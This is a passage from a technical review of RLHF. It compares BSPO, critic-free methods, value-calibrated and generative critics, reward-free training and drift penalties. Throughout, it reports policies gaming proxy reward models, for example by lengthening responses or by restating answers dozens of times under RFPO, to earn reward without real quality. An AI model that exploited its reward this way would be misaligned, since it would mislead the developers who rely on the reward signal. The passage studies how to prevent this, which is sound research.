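Response length also differed between the methods. With plain PPO and uncertainty-weighted optimisation, responses grew almost to the maximum length, a common sign that a policy is exploiting a reward model's tendency to score detailed responses higher. The KL penalty and worst-case optimisation produced shorter responses, while constrained PPO's lengths varied unpredictably. BSPO's responses settled at a moderate length, although the method doesn't control length directly.

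### Do unsupported tokens explain the gains?

Dai and colleagues counted the unsupported tokens in each response during training. The count rose sharply when the traditional methods began to over-optimise, but stayed low throughout with BSPO. This shows that the penalty affected the policy, but it is weak evidence that β actually supported the responses, because the count relies on the same estimate of β that BSPO uses in training. The gold reward is a more independent check.

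They tested the explanation more directly by measuring how often the proxy agrees with the gold model. They repeated this test over three runs of plain PPO with different random seeds.

| Seed | Agreement on supported responses (%) | Agreement on unsupported responses (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91 | 58.10 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.56 | 62.25 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.81 | 59.01 | 15.8 |

The proxy was clearly less reliable on unsupported responses in every run. But the test doesn't show that the unsupported tokens caused the errors. A response counts as unsupported if it contains one such token, and long responses have more chances to include one. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of 100-token responses will count as unsupported, compared with 55% of 400-token responses. PPO's responses also grew longer as training went on, so length or general drift could explain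 part of the gap. Comparing responses of equal length from the same stage of training would help separate these causes.

Another experiment compared BSPO with KL penalties of several strengths. As a KL-penalised policy moved away from the initial model, its gold reward rose and then fell. BSPO reached a higher KL divergence without a fall in gold reward. The supported critic was designed to allow this, since it places no limit on distance from the initial model as long as the tokens are supported. So the KL divergence at which one method starts to over-optimise is a poor predictor of where another will.

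### GPT-4o as the judge

Reward models are more consistent than human annotators, so Dai and colleagues ran a second experiment without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback's preference labels. It reached 82.94% test accuracy, and they used it to train policies with PPO, worst-case optimisation and BSPO. GPT-4o then compared responses from the initial model and from each policy after 79 and 158 steps. The team calculated Elo ratings from the win rates.

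| Method | Elo at step 79 | Elo at step 158 | Wins against the initial model at step 158 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 1178 | 1178 | – |
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 46.8 |
| Worst-case optimisation | 1202 | 1195 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 61.5 |

The proxy reward rose for all three methods, but only BSPO's rating rose between the two checkpoints. In direct comparisons at step 158, GPT-4o preferred BSPO to PPO 63.1% of the time and to worst-case optimisation 56.8% of the time.

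PPO's decline was quite small, from winning 50.8% of comparisons with the initial model to winning 46.8%, although Dai and colleagues describe it as severe. More surprisingly, PPO had hardly improved by step 79, which makes it a weak competitor. The experiment left out PPO with a KL penalty, the method that most developers would otherwise use. GPT-4o is also not a very independent judge, because UltraFeedback's labels came from the closely related GPT-4. The test shows that BSPO works with realistic preference labels, but it gives little evidence of how people would rate the responses.

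### Noise, other data and the two constants

To imitate careless annotators, Dai and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels used to train the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. Every method reached a lower gold reward than before, but BSPO still avoided over-optimisation and did best. They also repeated the experiment on AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, with 20,000 relabelled pairs. The proxy was less accurate there, and both PPO and worst-case optimisation over-optimised sooner. BSPO was again the only method whose gold reward kept rising.

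Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with DPO. DPO beat the initial model in 65.9% of comparisons and the over-optimised PPO policy in 62.3%, but it beat BSPO in only 26.3%. With an added supervised fine-tuning loss, DPO beat BSPO in 29.7%. They attribute BSPO's advantage to exploration, since BSPO can try new responses during training and DPO can't. The advantage may therefore come from online reinforcement learning in general, once something prevents over-optimisation, rather than from the supported critic in particular.

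BSPO adds two constants for the developer to choose, a threshold $\varepsilon_\beta$ and an unsupported value $V_{\min}$. Thresholds of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ worked well, while $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$ gave slower improvement. Too high a threshold penalises ordinary tokens, and too low a threshold misses some unfamiliar ones. The choice of $V_{\min}$ mattered even less. With a lowest reward of −10, settings of −10, −15, −20 and −25 gave similar training curves.

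That second result is ambiguous because $\lambda$ is unknown. At $\lambda = 0.95$, changing $V_{\min}$ from −10 to −25 would raise the penalty on an isolated unsupported token from 0.5 to 1.25 points, and the similar curves would mean that even the weakest penalty was enough. At $\lambda = 1$, $V_{\min}$ would have almost no effect on the average update, which would itself explain the similar curves. The large difference between BSPO and plain PPO makes $\lambda = 1$ unlikely, unless BSPO's KL penalty caused that difference. A run that varied only $\lambda$ would resolve the ambiguity.

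### An independent test

Ono and colleagues compared BSPO and other methods with their own, SignCert-PO, which gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model's last layer would flip the sign of the response's advantage. The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. The tests used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on TL;DR summarisation and AlpacaFarm. The figures are each method's percentage win rate against reference answers, as judged by a gold model.

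| Task and model | SFT | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

BSPO was the best method with Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, and it nearly doubled Dr.GRPO's win rate with Pythia 1B. Ono and colleagues ran BSPO with three random seeds only in these two settings, and its results varied little between seeds. A different judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave lower win rates for Pythia 1B but still ranked BSPO (21.9%) above Dr.GRPO (13.3%).

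The other four settings, with one seed each, were less favourable to BSPO. On TL;DR with the larger models, BSPO was 14 and 27 points worse than Dr.GRPO, which had no special protection beyond a KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, BSPO beat Dr.GRPO by less than Dr.GRPO's variation between seeds, and both left the model worse than before reinforcement learning. By contrast, Dai and colleagues reported steady improvement on the same dataset with a different policy and proxy.

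In the TL;DR tests, Dr.GRPO over-optimised badly with Pythia 1B. Its win rate peaked at 55.8% during training and ended at 21.0%, so a restraint could prevent a lot of damage. With Qwen2.5 3B, Dr.GRPO ended at 89.9%, and penalising every unsupported token probably removed useful tokens along with harmful ones. Even with Pythia 1B, BSPO's final win rate of 40.4% was well below the 55.8% a developer could have kept by stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak, if the gold model had been available to identify it.

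These results don't refute the original ones, because reimplementing BSPO means guessing some of its settings. Ono and colleagues tried three values of $\varepsilon_\beta$ from the range that had worked before and kept the best one for each dataset. But reimplementing BSPO also means choosing a $\lambda$, which could make the penalty several times stronger or weaker than in the original. They also used BSPO as a baseline for their own method, for which they tried six settings.

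In their tests, BSPO took 9.9 seconds per training step with Pythia 1B and 13.4 seconds with Qwen2.5 1.5B, about 32% and 25% more than Dr.GRPO. Dai and colleagues reported negligible overhead, which is compatible with these results because they compared BSPO with PPO, which already trains a critic.

The two sets of experiments also differ in which models wrote the responses in the preference data. Ono and colleagues followed the standard recipe, in which the SFT model writes both responses in every pair, so a separate estimate of the behaviour policy β adds little to an ordinary KL penalty. UltraFeedback's responses came from many models, so its preference data support tokens that Alpaca-7B would rarely write. If this explains why BSPO did better in the original experiments, its advantage over a KL penalty should grow as β moves away from the reference policy. Neither group varied the source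 of the pairs while keeping everything else fixed, so nobody has tested that prediction.

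## When is a learned critic accurate enough to rely on?

BSPO deliberately lowers the critic's values for unsupported tokens, but its values for other tokens still have to be accurate, because they also influence the policy at any $\lambda$ below 1. Many developers have decided that a critic isn't accurate enough to be worth training. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted the research on language models by type of algorithm and found that methods without a critic dominate and few bootstrap.

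### Why developers dropped the critic

GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) estimate advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. For response $i$ in a group of $K$, RLOO uses

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

and gives this number to every token in the response. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group instead, and usually divides by the standard deviation.

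Suppose a group in the two-token problem consists of "A c", "A d", "B e" and "B z", with proxy rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 6. RLOO gives both tokens of "B z" an advantage of 4.67, and both tokens of "B e" an advantage of −2. The high score is due to z, but RLOO can't separate z's contribution from B's using one group. The estimate is unbiased, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so B gets the right credit on average over many groups.

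Developers accepted this coarser credit partly to save memory. The critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen one. Training a critic with 4 billion parameters therefore takes about 64 GB.

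A critic is also hard to train when only the last token has a reward, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out. At the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$, the targets for early values depend almost entirely on later estimates, which may be wrong.

Learned critics are often inaccurate at the start of training. Many developers initialise the critic from the reward model, which was trained to score only the final token. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* found that such a critic's values rise as the response gets longer, apparently because earlier prefixes look incomplete. PPO wrongly treats each rise as progress. If the value rises by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage is overestimated by about 0.2 for a token far from the end, but by less than 0.05 for a token five places from the end. In the experiments, this bias towards early tokens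 led the policy to write much shorter responses, and its accuracy fell.

*Back to Basics* provided early evidence that RLHF could work without a critic. It compared six methods on preference data, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the win rates (%) of four of these methods against the reference summaries on TL;DR and the preferred replies on Anthropic-HH.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | Anthropic-HH, Pythia | Anthropic-HH, Llama |
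|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a critic as baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The critic was no better than a running average of past rewards. But PPO's replies with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so PPO may have collapsed in the way just described. The results are a fair warning about critics with default settings, but weaker evidence of how well a good critic would do. The study also didn't examine over-optimisation.

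### Training the critic before the policy

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* tested two fixes, together called value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). The policy stays frozen at first, while the critic learns to predict the complete returns of the policy's responses. Once policy training begins, the critic's targets use $\lambda = 1$ and the policy's advantages use a smaller $\lambda$.

The experiments trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with checked answers. Ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a longer response limit, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

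With a pretrained critic, AIME accuracy was 34.3% when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. At 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only 0.00004 for a token 1,000 places before the end, so nearly all of that token's credit comes from the critic. This critic was therefore accurate enough to steer the policy. In *Back to Basics*, by contrast, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1.

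More critic pretraining did not always help. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The critic may have begun to overfit by 150 steps.

Li and colleagues blame much of the instability on the policy updates. In their maths runs, 23 of the 29 that took several gradient steps per batch failed, compared with 8 of the 45 that took only one. The runs also differed in starting model, response limit and reward, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference.

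### Explained variance

A developer can check a critic during training by its explained variance, the share of the variation in final rewards that its predictions account for:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(G - \hat V(s)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the total reward that followed state $s$. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant, and a negative value means that it does worse.

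Suppose half the responses answer an easy question, which the model gets right 80% of the time, and half answer a hard one, which it gets right 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.25. A critic that predicts exactly 0.8 and 0.2 leaves a residual variance of 0.16, so its explained variance is $1 - 0.16/0.25 = 0.36$. No critic can do better before the model starts writing, because the remaining variation comes from tokens the model hasn't sampled yet.

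If the critic's predictions are too high or too low by 0.2 at random, the remaining variance rises to 0.20 and the explained variance falls to 0.20. The explained variance is zero with errors of 0.3 and −0.28 with errors of 0.4.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive the general rule. Let $S$ be the variance of the true values across states, $E$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $N$ the variance due to later random choices. If the errors are independent of those later choices, then

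$$\text{EV} = \frac{S - E}{S + N}.$$

In the example, $S$ is 0.09 and $N$ is 0.16. The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether the true values vary more than the critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$, a critic gives less noisy advantages than a constant baseline if its explained variance is positive, and noisier ones if it is negative.

Their method, Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO), computes this number for each group of responses and uses the critic as the baseline if the number is positive and the group average otherwise. Pan and colleagues tested it on two grid puzzles (Sokoban and FrozenLake), a simulated shopping site and competition maths. The table gives success rates as percentages.

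| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Maths | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

The critic helped most on multi-turn tasks and hardly at all on maths, where PPO and GRPO performed about equally. During roughly the first 150 steps on Sokoban, PPO's explained variance was low and its gradients were unusually large. Using the group average for the first 50 steps, or training the critic alone for 200 steps first, sped up learning. Moving EVPO's switching point 0.1 or 0.2 above or below zero made the results worse.

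These success rates come from each method's best checkpoint and only 32 test problems per task, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. EVPO also saves no memory, because it has to keep training the critic even when not using it.

Explained variance can make a critic look more useful than it is. The critic in the example only separates easy questions from hard ones, which a group average does too. It predicts 0.8 for every response to the easy question, so its explained variance among those responses is zero. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by using responses to a single prompt. This matters in practice because in Li and colleagues' maths experiments, differences between problems accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the critic's predictions after 256 tokens.

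The group average also has some error. For a question the model gets right half the time, the average over seven other responses has a standard error of 0.19.

### Critics that reason before estimating

A standard critic estimates value in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this may be too little computation, because estimating a value can require working out how the rest of the solution will go. They trained standard critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy, with ten random seeds per size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between seeds.

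Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) has the critic write a short analysis of the partial solution and then give a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a stronger model is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. Even GPT-5 was less accurate as a critic without this context, with its mean squared error rising from 0.129 to 0.164. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic was more accurate than GPT-5 in both cases, with an error of 0.051 with the context and 0.058 without it.

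GenAC reduced the error by 20% on problems like those in training and by about half on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In a harder test, each critic had to pick the most promising of several candidate next passages. With two candidates, the standard critic was right 60% of the time, not far above chance, and the generative critic was right 71% of the time. With eight candidates, they were right 20% and 33% of the time, respectively.

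The final policies differed much less, averaging 51.9% for GenAC, 50.4% for VC-PPO, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO across six maths benchmarks. VC-PPO had a large lead over GRPO in its own paper, but led by only 0.2 points here, with a different model and training set. GenAC's better estimates gained it only 1.5 points over VC-PPO, but it needed about 2.1 times as much computation per step as PPO.

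### Critics with access to the answer

A critic runs only during training, so it can be given information that the policy won't have. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics either a reference solution or the other responses in the group with their rewards. A critic that has the solved grid of a Sudoku can check a half-finished attempt against it, whereas an ordinary critic has to work out most of the puzzle.

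Given the earlier text, any extra information the critic receives must be independent of the token whose advantage the algorithm is computing. Otherwise the baseline no longer cancels in the expected gradient. In the extreme case, a critic that receives the response's own final reward can predict it perfectly. Its explained variance is then 1, but every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The critic can safely receive a fixed solution or other responses that the policy sampled independently.

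Venkatraman and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Sudoku, general reasoning puzzles and a task of predicting programs' inputs or outputs. All runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic could help only by reducing noise. The privileged critic gave the highest training reward in every setting, and its advantage over an ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku. On the programming task, where the privileged critic saw the other responses instead of a solution, it did better than the group average, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse. Each comparison had only two or three seeds and measured reward during training, not on separate test problems.

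The same paper also proposes TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

$$b = (1-\rho)\, b_{\text{group}} + \rho\, \hat V(s).$$

TETHER starts at $\rho = 0$ and chooses later values of $\rho$ based on how well the mixture predicted rewards in earlier batches. It beat the ordinary critic on all four test tasks, which included formal proofs. It beat the group average on two tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

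Venkatraman and colleagues stress that $\rho$ must not depend on rewards from the batch to which it applies, because that would bias the gradient. EVPO breaks this rule when it uses a group's own rewards to choose that group's baseline. EVPO's guarantee of lower variance also holds only for the true explained variance, not for an estimate from a small group.

### When the critic becomes the reward

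Li and colleagues trained a policy with a frozen critic as its only reward. They call the method Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) because this training needs no external reward. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO for 800 steps, checking about 560,000 answers to maths problems. They then used the critic's value at the last token to estimate the chance that an answer was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem, the critic gave the correct one the higher value about 84% of the time.

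The critic was also biased against longer responses. They were wrong more often, but even among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (a correlation of −0.43 between length and score). This error would only add noise if the critic were used as a baseline. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The critic's average overestimate of the success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70, and accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points. This is over-optimisation, with the critic's score as the proxy reward and the answer checker as the gold reward.

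Li and colleagues then subtracted a correction for length from the score, estimated separately for correct and incorrect responses so that it wouldn't remove the real difference in accuracy between short and long ones. Four runs used the score directly as the reward, with different amounts of correction. In the table, the correction is given relative to the gap in score between correct and incorrect responses. The starting policy scored 21.2% on AIME 2026, and PPO with checked answers peaked at 25.0%.

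| Strength of correction | Change in response length | Best AIME score (%) | Final AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The strongest correction made the policy lengthen its responses instead. This correction briefly beat PPO by a wide margin, so the critic's score contained useful information. But by step 250, the policy stated its answer an average of 68 times per response, up from 1.8 at the start. The average score stayed close to the true success rate throughout, so it did not reveal the decline.

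The final version of RFPO converts the corrected score to a yes-or-no reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat V(x,y) - b(\ell) > 0.5215, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $b(\ell)$ is the correction for a response of length $\ell$. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of responses above it matched the share of correct answers in a sample of 512. A response above the threshold gains nothing from a still higher score, so the policy has no incentive to keep changing its length. The correction was necessary too. With a threshold of 0.6 and no correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps.

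With both parts in place, length stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of more than 300 steps. One of the resulting policies averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with checked answers. But the starting policy already scored 40.0%, so PPO gained only 1.8 points, which left little room for a difference between the two methods to appear.

The yes-or-no reward stopped the policy from gaining reward through length, but it didn't end over-optimisation. The gap between the share of responses that earned the reward and the share with correct answers grew from 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points at the start to 4.5 to 5.4 by step 300. The true success rate on training problems rose by only one or two percentage points, so most of the increase in reward came from wrong answers. A wrong response just below the threshold can still earn the full reward after a small rise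 in its score. Checking the answers in a random half of the responses cut the final gap to 1.3 percentage points. None of these runs had a KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have slowed the growth of the gap.

RFPO failed badly when responses no longer resembled the critic's training data. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of responses finished, and only 21% of those above the threshold were correct. Training under that limit lowered accuracy on test problems from 49.1% to 39.1%. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the responses were unfinished, yet RFPO did slightly better than PPO under the same limit.

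Freezing the critic shortened each training step by 28%, which saved 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. Training the critic had taken 901 GPU-hours, so a developer who doesn't already have one would need more than eight such runs to save that much compute.

### Baseline or objective?

Shan and colleagues argue that value models resist reward hacking because they serve as baselines and don't change the expected objective. At $\lambda = 1$, this is correct for the critic's own errors, but the policy can still exploit a faulty reward model because a baseline doesn't remove the reward's mistakes. RFPO shows this limit in a single system, where the same frozen network provides both the baseline and the reward. The network's length bias is harmless in the baseline, but the policy can exploit it when it affects the reward.

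| Design | What the critic supplies | Effect of an error in the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged critics and TETHER, at $\lambda = 1$ | Baseline | More noise, same expected update |
| VC-PPO, with $\lambda < 1$ for the policy | Most of the credit for early tokens | Biased updates, until new returns correct the critic |
| DVPO | All of the credit, from frozen values | Biased updates with no correction |
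| RFPO | The reward, from frozen values | The policy can earn reward from the error |

VC-PPO lies between the extremes. If the policy exploits a prefix that the critic overrates, the resulting responses earn less reward than the critic predicted, and training lowers the prefix's value. DVPO, which pretrains a value model on preference data, has no such correction, so RFPO's results are a reason to check DVPO's values for length bias and similar errors. BSPO's restraint requires $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy, so its critic is not as safe as a pure baseline.

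Most of the evidence for reintroducing critics comes from maths problems and puzzles with checkable answers. Pan and colleagues say that explained variance may behave differently in some cases, including with learned reward models. In RLHF, explained variance, like the Bellman error, measures how well the critic predicts the reward model's score, not whether that score is right. To detect a wrong score, a developer would have to compare the critic's values with new human judgements of responses from the current policy.

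## Which measure of drift guards against reward-model errors?

Even a perfect critic reproduces the reward model's mistakes, so only a limit on the policy's drift can protect against them. There are four main ways to measure that drift. The usual one is the KL divergence of the policy's token choices from those of the reference policy. A second is the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. A third compares occupancy, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The last is support, meaning only whether the preference data contain a token in that context.

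### How far a response's probability can rise

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each response's probability:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12 \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2 = \tfrac12\big(C(\pi) - 1\big), \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

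The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is 1 when the policy $\pi$ matches the reference policy. For a policy that always writes the same response, it is 1 divided by that response's reference probability. In the two-token problem, the coefficient is 4 for always writing "A d" and 200 for always writing "B z", while the KL divergences are 1.4 and 5.3 nats.

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{(R(y)-V)/\tau}$, where $V$ is the soft value of the prompt. To find the multiplier under a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, set the derivative of reward minus penalty to the same constant for every response that the policy still writes. This gives

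$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{R(y) - c}{\tau}\right),$$

where $c$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by $\Delta$, the multiplier can't exceed $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ under KL or $1 + \Delta/\tau$ under chi-squared. With $\Delta = 5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that a penalty that adds the two divergences also has a linear limit, up to a constant factor. (This is a different team from the one behind DVPO.)

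A support restraint sets the multiplier to zero for any response with an unsupported token and doesn't limit it for other responses. The table applies the three rules to the two-token problem.

| Restraint | Multiplier for "B z" | Probability of "B z" | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\tau = 1$ | 68 | 0.34 | 3.03 | 0.29 |
| KL, $\tau = 5$ (about the best for true reward) | 2.6 | 0.013 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
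| Chi-squared, $\tau = 1$ | 5.7 | 0.029 | 1.57 | 1.35 |
| Chi-squared, $\tau = 0.275$ (the best for true reward) | 18 | 0.091 | 2.36 | 1.64 |
| Support | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The same $\tau$ doesn't give KL and chi-squared penalties the same strength, so the fair comparison is between each at its best setting. Chi-squared then does better because it can raise "A d" from 25% to 91% while multiplying the probability of "B z" by only 18, so "B z" stays fairly rare. A KL penalty weak enough to favour "A d" that strongly makes "B z" dominate.

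KL and chi-squared are both f-divergences, a broad family that *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses as a whole because earlier theory had mostly studied KL. Under any smooth penalty in this family, a response's multiplier depends only on its proxy reward, so two responses with the same score get the same multiplier even if one score is accurate and the other is wrong. Chi-squared helps with "B z" because that response is rare; it does not detect the error in the reward.

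Measuring drift by occupancy adds little in ordinary RLHF. Each state is the whole text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the policy's token choices determine which states it visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between occupancies equals the usual sum of per-token KL divergences. If the whole response counts as one action, every f-divergence is also the same whether it is computed over occupancies or actions. An occupancy penalty on text therefore has the same limitations as the divergence it uses.

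The strength of a chi-squared penalty depends on whether the developer measures divergence per token or over the whole response. If the coverage coefficient is 1.05 at each of 300 tokens, the per-token divergences add up to only 7.5, but the coefficient for the whole response is $1.05^{300}$, or about 2.3 million. A sum of per-token chi-squared penalties is therefore far weaker than the whole-response penalty in the theory.

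### When reward errors have heavy tails

In the two-token problem, a strong enough KL penalty at least prevents harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case in which no KL strength is enough. Their condition concerns the proxy rewards of responses from the reference policy. The distribution of these rewards is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential:

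$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{st}\, P(R > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

If this holds and the average reward is finite, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an expected proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the total probability of responses that score above $t$ to $g/t$, and scale down all the others. The policy now scores more than $t$ with probability $g/t$, which adds at least about $g$ points to its average. The KL divergence is at most about

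$$\frac{g}{t}\,\log \frac{1}{P(R > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. If $P(R > t) = t^{-3}$ and $g = 5$, the cost is about 0.07 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.00014 nats at a threshold of one million. With the light tail $P(R > t) = e^{-t}$, the cost stays near 5 nats however high the threshold. The result also applies to language models because their transitions are deterministic, so a suitable choice of next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses.

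If the true reward has a light-tailed distribution, a KL divergence close to zero keeps its average close to the reference policy's. The policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The soft Bellman equations fail here too, because the average of $e^{R/\tau}$ is infinite at every $\tau$ and the penalised objective has no maximum.

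Would chi-squared do better? Its cost for the same construction is roughly the square of the new probability divided by the old one. In the $t^{-3}$ example at a threshold of 1,000, the coverage coefficient is about 25,000, although the KL divergence is only 0.07 nats. More generally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R] \le \sigma_R \sqrt{C(\pi) - 1},$$

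where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A small chi-squared divergence thus allows only a small gain in proxy reward, provided that $\sigma_R$ is finite. With an even heavier tail, such as $t^{-1.5}$, the standard deviation is infinite and the construction defeats chi-squared as well. A support restraint blocks the construction only if the extreme scores go to unsupported text.

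The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training. They also point out that the problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, although an outlier in Starling's scores for random tokens made that result ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, since no developer would use a random policy as the reference.

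Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could cover only a tiny part of the possible texts.

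Light tails don't guarantee safety either. If the error is independent of the true reward, and both have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, the tilt $e^{R/\tau}$ splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Weakening the penalty then raises the true reward just as if there were no error. But errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every quality level, but has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses (true rewards between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. Almost every response with an extremely high proxy reward is then a mediocre one with a large error. As the proxy reward rises, the average true reward tends to 1 (not 0, as they say). Their point still holds, because with independent errors the average would grow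 without limit.

They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. So the heavy-tail theorem shows a limit on what KL can guarantee, but it probably doesn't explain most of the over-optimisation developers have observed.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The case for chi-squared rests on an inequality that *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also uses. If $e(y)$ is the reward model's error on a response, then

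$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e(y)]\big| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)^2]}.$$

The coverage coefficient thus limits how much an error that is small on average under the reference policy can grow under the trained policy. In the two-token problem, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.57. For a policy that always writes "B z", the limit is $\sqrt{200} \times 0.57 = 8$, which equals the reward model's error on that response.

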